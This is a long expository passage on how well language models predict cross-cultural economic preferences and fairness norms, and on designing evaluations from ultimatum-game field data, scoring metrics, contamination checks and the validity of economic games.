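Six societies are too few to show where models go wrong in general. A much larger test uses the Global Preference Survey, which is based on interviews with about 80,000 people in 76 countries with roughly 90% of the world's population and income. It measured willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment).

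None of the questions is about how to divide money fairly, but some are closely related. To measure negative reciprocity, interviewers asked people how willing they were to punish someone who treated them unfairly, even if doing so might leave them worse off, and then asked the same about someone who treated others unfairly. These choices are much like those facing an ultimatum responder and a third-party punisher, respectively. To measure altruism, they asked how much of an unexpected windfall people would donate. The answers concern hypothetical cases, not choices with real money, and how well such answers predict behaviour is a separate question. *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, which analyses the survey, reports that the traits predict what people do in other parts of life, including helping others. It also finds that people differ even more within countries than between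 them.

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* repeated the survey with AI models in place of people. For each of about 70,000 real respondents in 74 countries, the researchers wrote a persona giving the person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated ability. They then asked the model the survey questions one at a time, in the local language and with sums in local currency. They ran eight set-ups between August 2024 and October 2025. Five used OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-4o mini twice, once in local languages and once entirely in English. The other three used DeepSeek V3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

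Each virtual respondent matches a real person in the survey, so the researchers could measure agreement person by person and then for whole countries. The table shows averages over all eight set-ups. The middle column shows the share of countries in which people the model rated higher on a trait also tended to score higher in the survey. The last column shows how often the models' answers reproduced a known pattern between countries, such as people in richer countries being more patient.

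| Trait | Countries with positive individual agreement | Country-level patterns reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 99% | 28% |
| Patience | 97% | 16% |
| Altruism | 93% | 42% |
| Negative reciprocity | 85% | 3% |
| Positive reciprocity | 83% | 13% |
| Trust | 51% | 14% |

The middle column makes the models look more accurate than they were, because it counts even a very weak correlation as positive. When a model rated one person one point higher than another, the real difference averaged only 0.09 points. After the researchers controlled for gender, age and self-rated ability, that fell to 0.02. The models therefore picked up some differences by gender and age, but almost nothing more about the individual.

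For trust, the direction agreed no more often than expected by chance. The result for negative reciprocity matters most for fairness, because the small-scale societies differed most in punishment. The models usually predicted roughly who within a country would be more willing to punish, but they reproduced only one of 32 patterns between countries.

GPT-4o reproduced 13 of the 35 country-level patterns, while GPT-4o mini, run in local languages, reproduced one. In the survey, a country's average patience rises with its income per person (correlation 0.63). This correlation was weaker in GPT-4o's answers (0.29) and negative in GPT-3.5's (−0.29).

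### How a model can know people but not countries

It may seem odd that a model could be right about individuals and wrong about the countries they make up. Here is an invented example with two countries, in which people rate their willingness to give to good causes from 0 to 10:

| | Country A: survey | Country A: model | Country B: survey | Country B: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
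| Younger women | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Older men | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Older women | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

In both countries, the model correctly predicts that women score one point higher than men and that older people score one point higher than younger people. A researcher who checked only those differences would find no errors. But the model's predictions are two points too low for everyone in Country A and two points too high for everyone in Country B, so it wrongly ranks Country B as more generous.

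Averaging usually improves a forecast because random errors about individuals cancel out. It doesn't help here because the model makes the same error about everyone in a country. Something similar apparently happened in the real test. When the researchers split each country's virtual respondents into two random halves, the two sets of country averages correlated at 0.99, so the models' averages were very stable even though many were wrong.

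Age and gender patterns are also easier to learn, because many of them are similar across countries. A model can learn from any country's text that men report taking more risks than women, which is true in most places. Predicting whether Kenyans or Peruvians are more willing to punish unfairness requires information about Kenya and Peru.

Even so, the models exaggerated some demographic patterns. In the survey, women score 0.10 standard deviations higher than men on altruism, but GPT-4o put the gap at 0.42 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.45. A model can get the direction of a difference right because it has learned a stereotype that happens to match it.

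The models' accuracy also varied by country. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* found better agreement in countries with higher incomes and better digital infrastructure. The number of people or internet users in a country made little or no difference, which would be surprising if the only problem were a shortage of text from poorer places. Income had a small effect too. The researchers estimated that a country ten times as rich as another would have an individual-level correlation only about 0.02 higher. The models did poorly on this kind of question nearly everywhere, and slightly worse in poor countries.

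### Do other methods do better?

Models can still be inaccurate when asked directly for a forecast, though this might work better than having them act out a persona. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, asked models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies. Elsewhere the models relied on inaccurate stereotypes, especially for the Middle East.

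Switching languages hasn't solved the problem either. In the study by Vicario and colleagues, the language of the question changed the model's moral judgments, but the resulting differences between countries didn't match the real ones. In the test with the Global Preference Survey, GPT-4o mini answered in both English and local languages. It reproduced seven of the 35 country-level patterns in English and one in local languages. The comparison is imperfect because a programming error in the local-language run discarded answers of zero to some questions and repeated the question until the model gave a different number. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model's answers represent a population when the model is questioned in that population's language.

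More encouragingly, *Beyond WEIRD* found that GPT-4's virtual respondents gave answers similar, on average, to those of people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation. The correlation between virtual and human answers was weaker outside the United States. Three countries and a few policy topics are also an easier test than 74 countries and six traits, and a model can come close to the average on many questions without predicting how a country's answers vary between questions.

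Many of these studies leave out a useful check, which is to compare the model with a simple formula. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* had four models predict how satisfied 64,000 people in 64 countries were with their lives, from descriptions of their circumstances and attitudes. An ordinary regression was off by 1.37 points on average, and the language models were off by between 1.57 and 1.80. The language models' largest errors were for countries that supply little of the text online. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people's answers in the same survey. Anyone who has such answers for a society can also use a regression, so the case for asking a language model is strongest where nobody has collected any.

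Most of the models in these tests are at least a year behind the current ones, so a model that predicts fairness norms better may already exist. In the Global Preference Survey test, though, newer versions weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash reproduced nine of the country-level patterns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced five. All of the Gemini versions and most of the GPT versions in that test were small, cheap models, so we can infer little from it about what the largest models can do.

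### Too little disagreement

A forecast can also be right on average and still misdescribe a society. Suppose half of a village's people offer 20% and the other half offer 50%, roughly as the Hadza do. A model that predicts 35% every time gets the average right, but nobody in the village offers 35%. An aid agency that relied on the model would expect every poor neighbour to receive a moderate share, when some would get half and others much less.

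The synthetic cultural agents couldn't have captured this. González Bonorino and colleagues say that each agent stands for a typical member of a society and doesn't represent differences between members. An agent's answers vary somewhat when it is asked the same question 100 times, but this is because the model picks its words with some randomness. The Hadza agent's 100 answers therefore don't show how 100 Hadza people would differ.

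In the Global Preference Survey test, the models' answers were far too alike, even though each of the tens of thousands of virtual respondents had a separate identity. The researchers counted the different scores that appeared in each country, and the models produced about a quarter as many as people did. For altruism, they produced a tenth as many. These ratios may exaggerate the problem, because the survey filled in some missing human answers with estimates, which adds extra values. Trust is the cleanest comparison because it rests on a single question with 11 possible answers. The most varied model on that question, GPT-3.5, used about 65% as many of the answers as people did.

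The models' answers were more uniform for people in richer countries, although one might expect the least variety for societies the models have the least information about. The greater variety for poorer countries doesn't necessarily reflect real differences among people there, because a model's answers will also vary when it is uncertain.

A persona made of age, gender and region leaves out most of what makes people differ. In the first round of field experiments, such traits and a player's society together explained little of the variation in offers. If a model gives the same answer for everyone who fits the same description, its answers will therefore vary too little, even if each one is the best single guess.

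Asking many different models would not help much either. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), 29 models differed less from one another in their attitudes to risk than 547 people did, and models from the same company tended to have similar attitudes.

Richer personas help. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, based each virtual player in the ultimatum game on one of 1,000 Americans, using that person's results from a long series of paid tasks. The results covered up to 21 traits, including altruism, patience and dislike of having less than others. Without this information, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 40 coins out of 100 almost every time, and all three models in the study accepted nearly any offer above 20.

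The researchers scored each model by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's answers would have to shift to match the distribution of human answers. Adding traits cut this distance by 58% to 69% for responders, using the set of traits that worked best for each model. For proposers it fell by only 14% to 33%. Kitadai and colleagues think this is because a responder's choice follows fairly directly from traits such as a dislike of inequality, while a proposer also has to guess what the other player will accept.

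This is the best evidence so far that a model can reproduce the spread of people's behaviour as well as the average. But the people were Americans, and the method worked because researchers had already measured 1,000 of them in detail. Nobody has comparable data for the Machiguenga, and collecting it would take much more fieldwork than repeating the ultimatum game with them.

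## How can the field data be made into an evaluation?

Only a comparison with each society's actual offers exposed the weakness of the synthetic cultural agents. Evaluators can make that comparison routine if they decide in advance which role the model takes, what it reads, which human answers to use as the reference, and how to score the difference.

### The role and the wording

The offers Kazakh herders in Mongolia made in the ultimatum game can be used to test a model as a player or as a predictor. In the player test, the prompt describes the game without mentioning Kazakhs, and the model makes its own offer. In the predictor test, the prompt also describes the herders, and the model predicts what they offered. The same data can't be used to test the model as a judge, because that requires a spectator task.

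The prompt should stay close to what the human players heard, because the stakes varied too much for a standard "$10" to represent them. Henrich and colleagues report that most groups in the first 15-society project played for about one day's wage, but the Kazakhs and Torguud played for eight days' wages. In Lamalera, the researcher used packs of cigarettes as the stake so that the game wouldn't look like gambling. The prompt should include these details, along with the facts that the players were anonymous and played once, in the late 1990s.

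*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping the human payment rules in the prompt even though nobody can pay a model. It also recommends comprehension questions for complicated tasks, and field researchers used such questions too. Where people could name any amount, the model should be able to as well. When Wang and colleagues made four models choose from a list instead, the answers of all four changed significantly in about half of the games.

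### Which people count as the reference?

The question "What do the Hadza offer?" has at least three correct answers. Proposers in a big camp offered 40% on average, those in small camps offered 27%, and the average for all camps was 33%. A forecast of 40% could be exactly right or seven points off, depending on which average the evaluator used. The evaluator therefore has to choose a group before seeing any forecasts and describe it in the prompt. The description should include who took part, because some samples were mostly men. Women made up only 13% of the Mapuche players and 19% of the Machiguenga players.

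The reference should be the full spread of offers, sorted into bins if necessary, rather than just the average. Rejections are harder to use because responders in the first project reacted only to the offers they received. The Orma, for instance, received no offers of 20% or less, so nobody can score a forecast of how they would have reacted to one. The second round of fieldwork is a better reference for rejections because it covered the whole range of offers.

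### Getting the data, and permission to use them

*Datasets*, a lab page at Harvard University, links to a spreadsheet of data from the first 15-society project and also lists the data for the 2010 study of markets and religion. Anyone can download the files, but the page states no licence, so an evaluator should ask before republishing them in a benchmark. The raw choices from the seven-society study of children are openly available as *Data from: The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*.

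Almås and colleagues state in their registration entry for the 60-country experiment that no public data are available. The entry dates from 2019, long before the study came out in a journal, so it may be out of date. Two related collections could supply further tests. *Data and Code for: "Universalism: Global Evidence"* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) comes from surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries. *Supplementary material from "Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies"* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues) lists a dataset on whether people treat outsiders impartially.

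Participants' consent sometimes rules out reusing the data. Spiliotopoulou's *Replication Data for: "Fairness ideals in inventory allocation"* keeps its files closed because the Dutch students agreed to have their data used only in that study. People who played in the 1990s were almost certainly not asked about testing AI models, so it is hard to say what their agreement covers. Reuse could also threaten privacy, since Camisea is a small village and a row giving a player's age, sex and household could be enough for a neighbour to recognize him.

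Even if individuals consented, their community may object to being used as a test item, especially if the results will describe "the Machiguenga" as stingy. The field researchers are usually the best people to ask, since many of them know the communities well. If permission to republish the data is in doubt, evaluators can publish only their code and summary statistics.

### Asking more than once

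A model's answers vary, so evaluators need more than one answer to each question. Wang and colleagues suggest using the developer's default temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and starting a new session for each answer, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Evaluators should record the exact model version and whether step-by-step reasoning was on, since Tak and colleagues found that reasoning pushes models towards the highest expected payoff. They should also count refusals and unusable answers. Only four of the 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how often these occurred.

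Because repeated sessions with a model don't amount to a sample of people, an evaluator can ask the model for a whole distribution, such as "40% of proposers would offer half, 20% would offer a third". The evaluator can also read the probabilities that the model assigns internally to each possible answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods and found that stated percentages matched people better for models trained to follow instructions.

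Which countries a model seems to match best can depend on how its answers are measured. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares internal probabilities, stated percentages and a blend anchored to the model's actual behavior, and finds that the blend changes the ranking of countries. It uses a separate test of everyday knowledge about food, work and celebrations in 11 countries to argue that the new ranking is more correct. An evaluator should therefore choose the method in advance or report results from more than one.

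Decision models, a newer kind of system, avoid the problem by returning a probability for every option instead of text. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested ten of them on five economic games, including the dictator and ultimatum games. They sorted offers into ten bins and ran each game 50 times. The four leading decision models matched the spread of human choices significantly more closely than language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons, though language models were better at picking the most common choice. The results don't cover named societies, because Saxena and colleagues didn't ask about any in their prompts. They also cite another study, which found that one of the four, Jev, defaults to American values.

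### Four scores

For each of *n* societies, *h* is the average human offer and *m* is the model's forecast of that offer, both as percentages of the stake.

**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the miss, whatever its direction:

MAE = (sum of |*m* − *h*| over all societies) ÷ *n*

**Wasserstein distance** compares whole distributions within one society. Let *M*(*x*) be the share of the model's offers that are *x*% or less, and *H*(*x*) the same for people. With offers in whole percentages:

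*W* = sum of |*M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)| for *x* = 0, 1, 2, … 99

The Wasserstein distance is the average shift, in percentage points, needed to make the model's answers match the village's offers. In the village where half of the people offer 20% and half offer 50%, a model that always answers 35% has the right average but a distance of 15. A model that answers 25% half the time and 45% the other half has a distance of 5. Always answering 20%, or always answering 50%, also gives a distance of 15, so the evaluator needs to report the error in the average as well to distinguish a wrong average from a missing spread.

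**Rank correlation** shows whether the model puts the societies in the right order. The evaluator ranks them by human offer and again by forecast, and calls the difference between a society's two ranks *d*:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The rank correlation is 1 if the model puts the societies in the same order as the field data, −1 if it reverses that order, and about 0 if its order is random. If some societies tie, the evaluator gives each of them the average of the ranks they would occupy, then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If a model forecasts the same offer for every society, the correlation is undefined.

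**Skill** compares the model with someone who gives the same answer for every society:

skill = 1 − (model's MAE ÷ MAE of the constant guess)

Perfect forecasts score 1, forecasts no better than the constant guess score 0, and worse ones score below 0. Hu and colleagues use the same idea in *SimBench*, but their baseline gives every answer equal probability. The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, closed about 41% of the gap between that baseline and the human answers. Ten models did worse than the baseline.

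A fifth score, used by Saxena and colleagues, is best not used alone. It compares one answer from the model with one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. Suppose 40% of villagers offer a 50% share, 35% offer a 40% share and 25% offer a 30% share. A model that always says 50% wins 60% of the time, while a real villager compared with another villager wins only 33% of the time. The model scores as more humanlike than a real villager because it never gives an unusual answer.

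### A good score from a forecaster who knows nothing

A model that forecasts an average ultimatum offer of 50% for each of the first 15 societies misses by 7 points for Lamalera, 2 for the Aché, and as many as 25 for the Quichua. The misses total 180 points across the 15 societies, so the model's average error is 12.0 points.

A model that forecasts 39% everywhere misses by 18 points in Lamalera and 14 for the Quichua, but by only a few points for most of the others. The misses add up to 95 points, an average of 6.3 across the 15 societies. The error has almost halved only because 39% is a better guess about people in general, since the model still gives the same answer for whalers and herders.

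The table adds three other forecasters. The first predicts 44% for every society, roughly what students in Pittsburgh or Tokyo offered. The second puts the societies in the right order but makes every forecast 12 points too high. The third uses the formula that Henrich and colleagues fitted to their two rankings of the societies, by payoffs to cooperation and by aggregate market integration. The table reports skill relative to the 39% guess.

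| Forecaster | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 12.0 | none | −0.89 |
| Always 44% | 7.3 | none | −0.16 |
| Always 39% | 6.3 | none | 0 |
| Right order, 12 points too high | 12.0 | 1.00 | −0.89 |
| Formula from the two rankings | 4.7 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

"Always 50%" has the same error and skill as the forecaster with the right order, even though it uses no information about the societies. Only the rank correlation shows that the forecaster knows which societies are more generous. A low error therefore doesn't prove cultural knowledge, though an aid agency might still prefer "always 39%" to the forecaster with the right order, because it needs to know roughly how much people will share.

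The skill score also depends on the baseline. Compared with "always 50%", guessing 39% for every society would have a skill of 0.47, which sounds impressive for a forecast that never varies. The 39% guess also has an unfair advantage, because 39% is the average of the offers it has to predict. Guessing each society's offer from the average of the other 14 would be fairer, and gives an error of 6.8. The formula has a similar advantage, because the team fitted it to these 15 offers. Even so, it gets an error of 4.7 using only two crude rankings, and a model that has read whole ethnographies ought to be able to match that.

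For the five societies with human data, the synthetic cultural agents' offers differed from the human offers by 18.6 points on average, which is worse than the 12.4-point error from always predicting 50%.

### What ten Kazakh pairs can show

All of these scores treat the human averages as the truth, but the Kazakh average comes from only ten proposers. Ten others would have produced a somewhat different number. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

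standard error = standard deviation of the offers ÷ √(number of proposers)

The raw data would give the standard deviation for each group. If it were 10 points in every group, the standard error for the Kazakhs, with 10 pairs, would be 10 ÷ √10, or 3.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 43%. The observed averages of eight of the other 14 societies fall inside that range. For the Shona, with 117 pairs, the interval would extend less than two points either side of the average.

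A forecaster who knew the average for all Kazakh herders would still miss the average of the ten sampled by about 2.5 points. Over all 15 societies, the unavoidable error is about 1.6 points if the standard deviation is 10 everywhere, or 2.4 if it is 15. An error of 5.1 rather than 5.4 is therefore not enough to show that one model is better than another. A model with an error close to zero has probably seen the published table.

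The Wasserstein distance has a similar floor. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) lists a lower bound of 2.0 rather than zero for one-round economic games, presumably because two samples of people never match exactly. With field data, an evaluator can estimate the floor by splitting a society's offers into random halves and measuring the distance between them. For a sample of ten Kazakhs, each half would contain five people, too few to give much idea of the spread.

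Rankings of the societies are also unreliable. The Kazakh average is only one point above the Torguud average, so a model should get no credit for ordering that pair correctly. With 15 societies, a rank correlation must reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with five societies, only a perfect ordering would be significant.

Rerunning an experiment with new people is the best way to find out how well any forecast could do. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing people and models, reran 15 of its experiments with 521 participants. The new human averages accounted for 84% of the variation in the original ones, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, so noisy data can't explain most of the model's shortfall. Few field sites have repeat data, but the Au, Hadza and Tsimane played in both rounds of fieldwork. The difference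 between each group's first and second averages would give a rough idea of how much error to allow in a forecast.

### Scoring luck and merit

The spectator task can test a model as a judge, and it has some advantages over the bargaining games. The model needs no money of its own, and its choice can have real consequences, because an evaluator can hire two workers and pay them whatever the model decides. Almås and colleagues adjusted the $6 for prices in each country, according to their 2020 slides, so a prompt about a named country should give the local equivalent. Each session should contain either the luck version or the merit version, because no human spectator saw both and a model that reads them together may infer that the test is about the difference between them.

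In the invented town from the 60-country discussion, 25% of people left the $6 alone after a lottery and 55% equalized. When the better worker earned the money in a performance contest, 50% left it alone and 20% equalized. The table compares the town's average Gini with those of two models. Model A always equalizes after a lottery and never moves any money after a contest. Model B moves some of the money in both cases.

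| | After a lottery | After a performance contest | Increase due to performance | Average error | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

Model B has less than half the error of Model A and is closer even on the increase due to performance. But its answers don't depend on whether luck or performance caused the inequality, which is the one thing the experiment changes. Model A applies the meritocratic view every time, although only about half of the world's people hold it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The Wasserstein distances are nearly equal because both models' answers lack the variety of the town's. An evaluator should report the luck and merit results separately and state whether the model accepts more inequality when performance caused it.

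The luck version is the harder and more useful test of a predictor, because countries differ most there. A model should at least be able to tell Norway from China. With about 333 spectators per version and a spread of choices like the town's, a country's average is accurate to within about 0.05, so it would be unfair to mark a model down for confusing countries with adjacent ranks in the middle of the ranking.

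Evaluators can also write items between the two extremes. In the framework of Preuss and colleagues, the probability that luck rather than performance decided the earnings can be anything from 0 to 1. For example, a spectator might learn that there was a 50% chance that a coin toss had picked the winner. A model that has only learned to answer "equalize" to lotteries and "leave it" to contests can't rely on either rule for these items.

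### Recall or understanding?

The offers from the first 15 societies have been in print since the early 2000s. If a model forecasts 26% for the Machiguenga, it may have inferred that figure from how they live or reproduced it from its training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains that this undermines validation, because if a model matches people only on material from its training data, the match doesn't show how well it will do on anything new. The paper cites a review in which only one of 53 studies had tested models on new scenarios.

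The simplest check is to test what the model can recall about a study. *CogGym* gave models the materials of published experiments, without internet access, and asked for the paper's title. Some could name it, but recognizing a study didn't seem to improve their fit to the human data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which researchers gave a model a paper's reference and main claim but no data, asked for the effect size, and flagged any answer very close to the published one.

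The equivalent test here is to ask the model what Henrich found in Camisea. A correct answer shows that the model could be reciting the result when it makes its forecast, but doesn't prove that it is. A wrong answer is only limited evidence that the model hasn't memorized the result, because a longer prompt with more details might still elicit the number.

A second approach is to change the wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording the questions of a well-known general knowledge exam cut six models' accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) reworded a famous fairness question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated it into ten languages and replaced the shovels with other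 goods, such as bread before a holiday. They also had GPT-4 write ten versions meant to produce different answers. The main pattern was still that left-wing personas objected more to price rises. The model therefore probably had not memorized one passage about snow shovels, but it could still have learned the general finding from other texts.

To check whether a model is recalling published results, an evaluator can give the society an invented name and leave the rest of its description unchanged. If the forecast stays the same, it didn't depend on the name. The model may still have recognized the society, though, since a people who hunt whales from an Indonesian island are identifiable under any name. If the forecast gets worse, the result is ambiguous, because removing the name keeps the model from using legitimate knowledge about the society as well as its memory of the published results.

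Altering the ethnographic details is more informative. Suppose a model forecasts ultimatum offers from a profile in which families grow nearly all their food, then from a copy in which they buy 80% of it. In the second round of fieldwork, a 20-point increase in the share of food bought went with offers about 2 points higher, so the forecast should rise by about 8 points. Changing the colour of the houses should not affect it. A model that gives the same forecast whether families grow or buy their food is either reciting a remembered answer or ignoring the profile. One that responds correctly to the changes has at least used the profile, though it may have memorized the theory that markets go with higher offers. The altered society doesn't exist, so there are no human offers to score the forecast against.

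Only new data can ensure that a model isn't recalling the result itself. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) split its test papers by year and found that a GPT-4o system did best on those from 2024, after the model's training data ended in October 2023. That is reassuring, but dates don't always show what was in the training data. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) points out that outsiders can't always verify a company's training cutoff. Results also circulate before publication. The 60-country team, for instance, presented charts for every country in 2020 and posted a working paper in March 2025, well before the study appeared in a journal. Both could be in the training data of a model trained in early 2026. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using field data that nobody has published in any form, as long as the data never go to a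 company that might train on them.

The strongest test is to register the predictions before the fieldwork, as González Bonorino and colleagues proposed. The evaluator saves a fixed copy of the model, turns off web search, and deposits its forecasts and the scoring rules with a public registry. A field team then runs the games. Open-weight models suit this best, since a company may withdraw a commercial model before the fieldwork is finished.

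Even an accurate forecast of new field results doesn't show how the model arrived at it. If the team visits another Machiguenga village, a model could do well by repeating the 26% from Camisea. The baselines should therefore include the published result from the most similar society, and the new sites should include some that differ from any in the literature. The evaluation also needs enough sites, because with only ten new societies the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be convincing. Once the results are published, later models can learn them too.

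## Do economic games measure fairness norms?

A model that correctly predicts every offer in the field data has learned how people play a game, but it has learned what they consider fair only if the game measures fairness. Critics have doubted that it does since researchers first ran these games outside universities. They question the games' construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users say it measures.

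### Fairness or fear of refusal?

Fear of refusal can raise an ultimatum offer as much as a wish to be fair. Henrich and colleagues tried to separate the two in the first 15 societies by working out the *income-maximizing offer* for each one. This is the offer that would earn a proposer the most on average, given how often responders there turn down each amount. With a stake of $100:

average income = (100 − offer) × (share of responders who accept it)

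Here are invented refusal rates for two villages, one strict and one easygoing:

| Offer | Strict: refused | Strict: proposer's average income | Easygoing: refused | Easygoing: proposer's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 70% | $27.00 | 20% | $72.00 |
| $20 | 50% | $40.00 | 5% | $76.00 |
| $30 | 25% | $52.50 | 0% | $70.00 |
| $40 | 5% | $57.00 | 0% | $60.00 |
| $50 | 0% | $50.00 | 0% | $50.00 |

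The income-maximizing offer is $40 in the strict village and $20 in the easygoing one. Suppose people in both villages offer $40 on average. In the strict village, someone who cared only about money and knew the refusal rates would make that offer. In the easygoing village, it earns the proposer $16 less on average than offering $20 would, so something other than informed self-interest must explain it.

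In every group where Henrich and colleagues could calculate the income-maximizing offer, the average offer was higher, and in about half of these groups the gap was too large to be chance. The Hadza and the Sangu farmers of Tanzania offered roughly what a money-maximizer would, so their offers alone are weak evidence of a fairness norm. The researchers could not calculate an income-maximizing offer for six societies, where responders either refused nothing or refused large offers as readily as small ones.

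A gap between the two offers doesn't prove fairness either, because cautious people may give up money to avoid a gamble, though their caution would have to be extreme. The Shona offers take the least caution to explain, and even they would require a player to be as happy with four cents for certain as with a 50% chance of $9. The researchers also tested Mapuche and Sangu players with gambles. These players liked risk on the whole, and how much they liked it didn't predict their offers.

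Ignorance of the odds is harder to rule out, because proposers had to guess the refusal rates. Henrich and colleagues recalculated the income-maximizing offer from 1,000 random resamples of each group's data and took the highest result, which is what a very pessimistic proposer would offer. The Machiguenga average offer of 26% was barely above that figure (25%), and the Mapuche and Orma averages were also close to theirs. People in these groups played as if the largest offer that anyone might refuse was sure to be refused. Only the Achuar and the Sangu herders offered well above what a very pessimistic proposer would.

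Comparing actual offers with the income-maximizing offer can rule out the explanation that proposers knew the odds of refusal and wanted only money. The comparison can't distinguish a fair-minded proposer from one who was nervous about being refused, and the income-maximizing offer is estimated from few refusals (only one among the Machiguenga).

Self-interest and norms may be compatible explanations for generous offers. In his commentary on the 2005 paper, Ken Binmore pointed out that any division of the money can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing plans alone. If responders plan to refuse anything under 40%, a selfish proposer's best plan is to offer 40%, and the responders never have to carry out their threat. A village of selfish people could keep up a custom of generous offers this way.

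In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse the offer. The Orma gave 70% as much in this game as they offered in the ultimatum game, the Hadza 60% and the Tsimane 86%. In these three societies, then, fear of refusal accounts for less than half of the typical offer.

### Does play predict life outside the game?

A player who gives away half of a researcher's money may be less generous with his own food or time. Gurven and Winking (2008), in *Collective Action in Action*, tested this among the Tsimane. People in the village of Cosincho played the dictator and ultimatum games at about the time the men could help dig an eight-metre communal well. Of the 41 men who could have helped, 19 worked at least once, and their offers in the games were much like those of the men who never did.

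The researchers also recorded who shared food, who visited whom and who served beer to guests. In another village, where people had played the third-party punishment game, a priest asked everyone to bring food to a feast. Members of 10 of the 85 households contributed food or work, and adults from 34 came to eat. Those who helped had been no more generous in the game.

Gurven and Winking ran 20 tests for a link between how people played the games and how they behaved in daily life. Two found a link at the lenient 10% threshold, about as many as chance would produce, and neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The samples were small, and the analysis of the well included only 18 men. The researchers calculated that correlations of 0.6 would have produced 19 significant results, and correlations of 0.2 only five. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong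 link, but not against a weak one.

The games may not be the only problem, because the everyday behaviours hardly predicted one another. Of the 15 possible pairs, only digging the well and serving beer were correlated. Circumstances mattered a lot. For example, none of the 14 men who lived by the main river, at least 20 minutes' walk from the well, did any digging. If a person's generosity depends this much on circumstances, there may be no general trait for a game to measure.

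*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) reports a larger test in London, in which 363 people played seven short games in the laboratory. On another day that week, as they left with £30 in notes and coins, a research assistant outside asked some of them to help carry boxes or lend him a phone, and others to give money to a charity or to the laboratory. Most of those asked for help gave it (88% carried the boxes), and between a third and three fifths of those asked for money gave some.

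Of 48 correlations between a decision in a game and behaviour outside the game, one was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. But each person met the assistant in only one situation, so no situation involved more than 73 people. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so this test, too, could easily miss a weak link.

Some other studies have found links. Of the earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list, seven reported significant correlations between games and behaviour in the field, five reported none and 14 had mixed results. Some of the positive results may be flukes, because journals prefer to publish positive results. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez later pooled the literature and found an average correlation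 of 0.14. At that size, play in the games accounts for about 2% of the variation in what people do elsewhere.

One problem is that researchers haven't agreed on what the games should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from the five leading economics journals and found that 34 connected their games to real settings, including charity, tipping, sibling rivalry, and the choice of tattoos and piercings. With so many possible settings, researchers can always explain a correlation if they find one, and can otherwise say that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour.

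Wang and Navarro-Martinez made a dictator game more like the situation it was supposed to predict. Participants played one or two versions of the game with about €5, and several days later they walked past a woman collecting for charity. The table gives the average gift in each version and the correlation between what each person gave in the game and what they gave the collector.

| Version of the game | Average gift | Correlation with the later donation |
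|---|---|---|
| Recipient is another participant | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| Recipient is a charity | €2.24 | about 0.18 |
| Charity, with money earned by typing | €1.34 | about 0.58 |
| Charity, earned money, collector at the door | €1.21 | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.65 is unusually high for two separate acts. However, the changes did not improve predictions of who would look into volunteering a few weeks later. Making a game more realistic seems to improve its predictions of behavior in the situation it imitates, but not its measurement of generosity in general.

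None of this settles whether the games measure norms, because a norm belongs to a group. Everyone in a village may agree that a decent person shares half, even though only some of them do. How a person plays could then fail to predict how they behave outside the game, even if the village's average play reflected the norm quite well. Gurven and Winking accept that group results have sometimes matched local values, as with the Orma and their levy.

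### What do players think they are playing?

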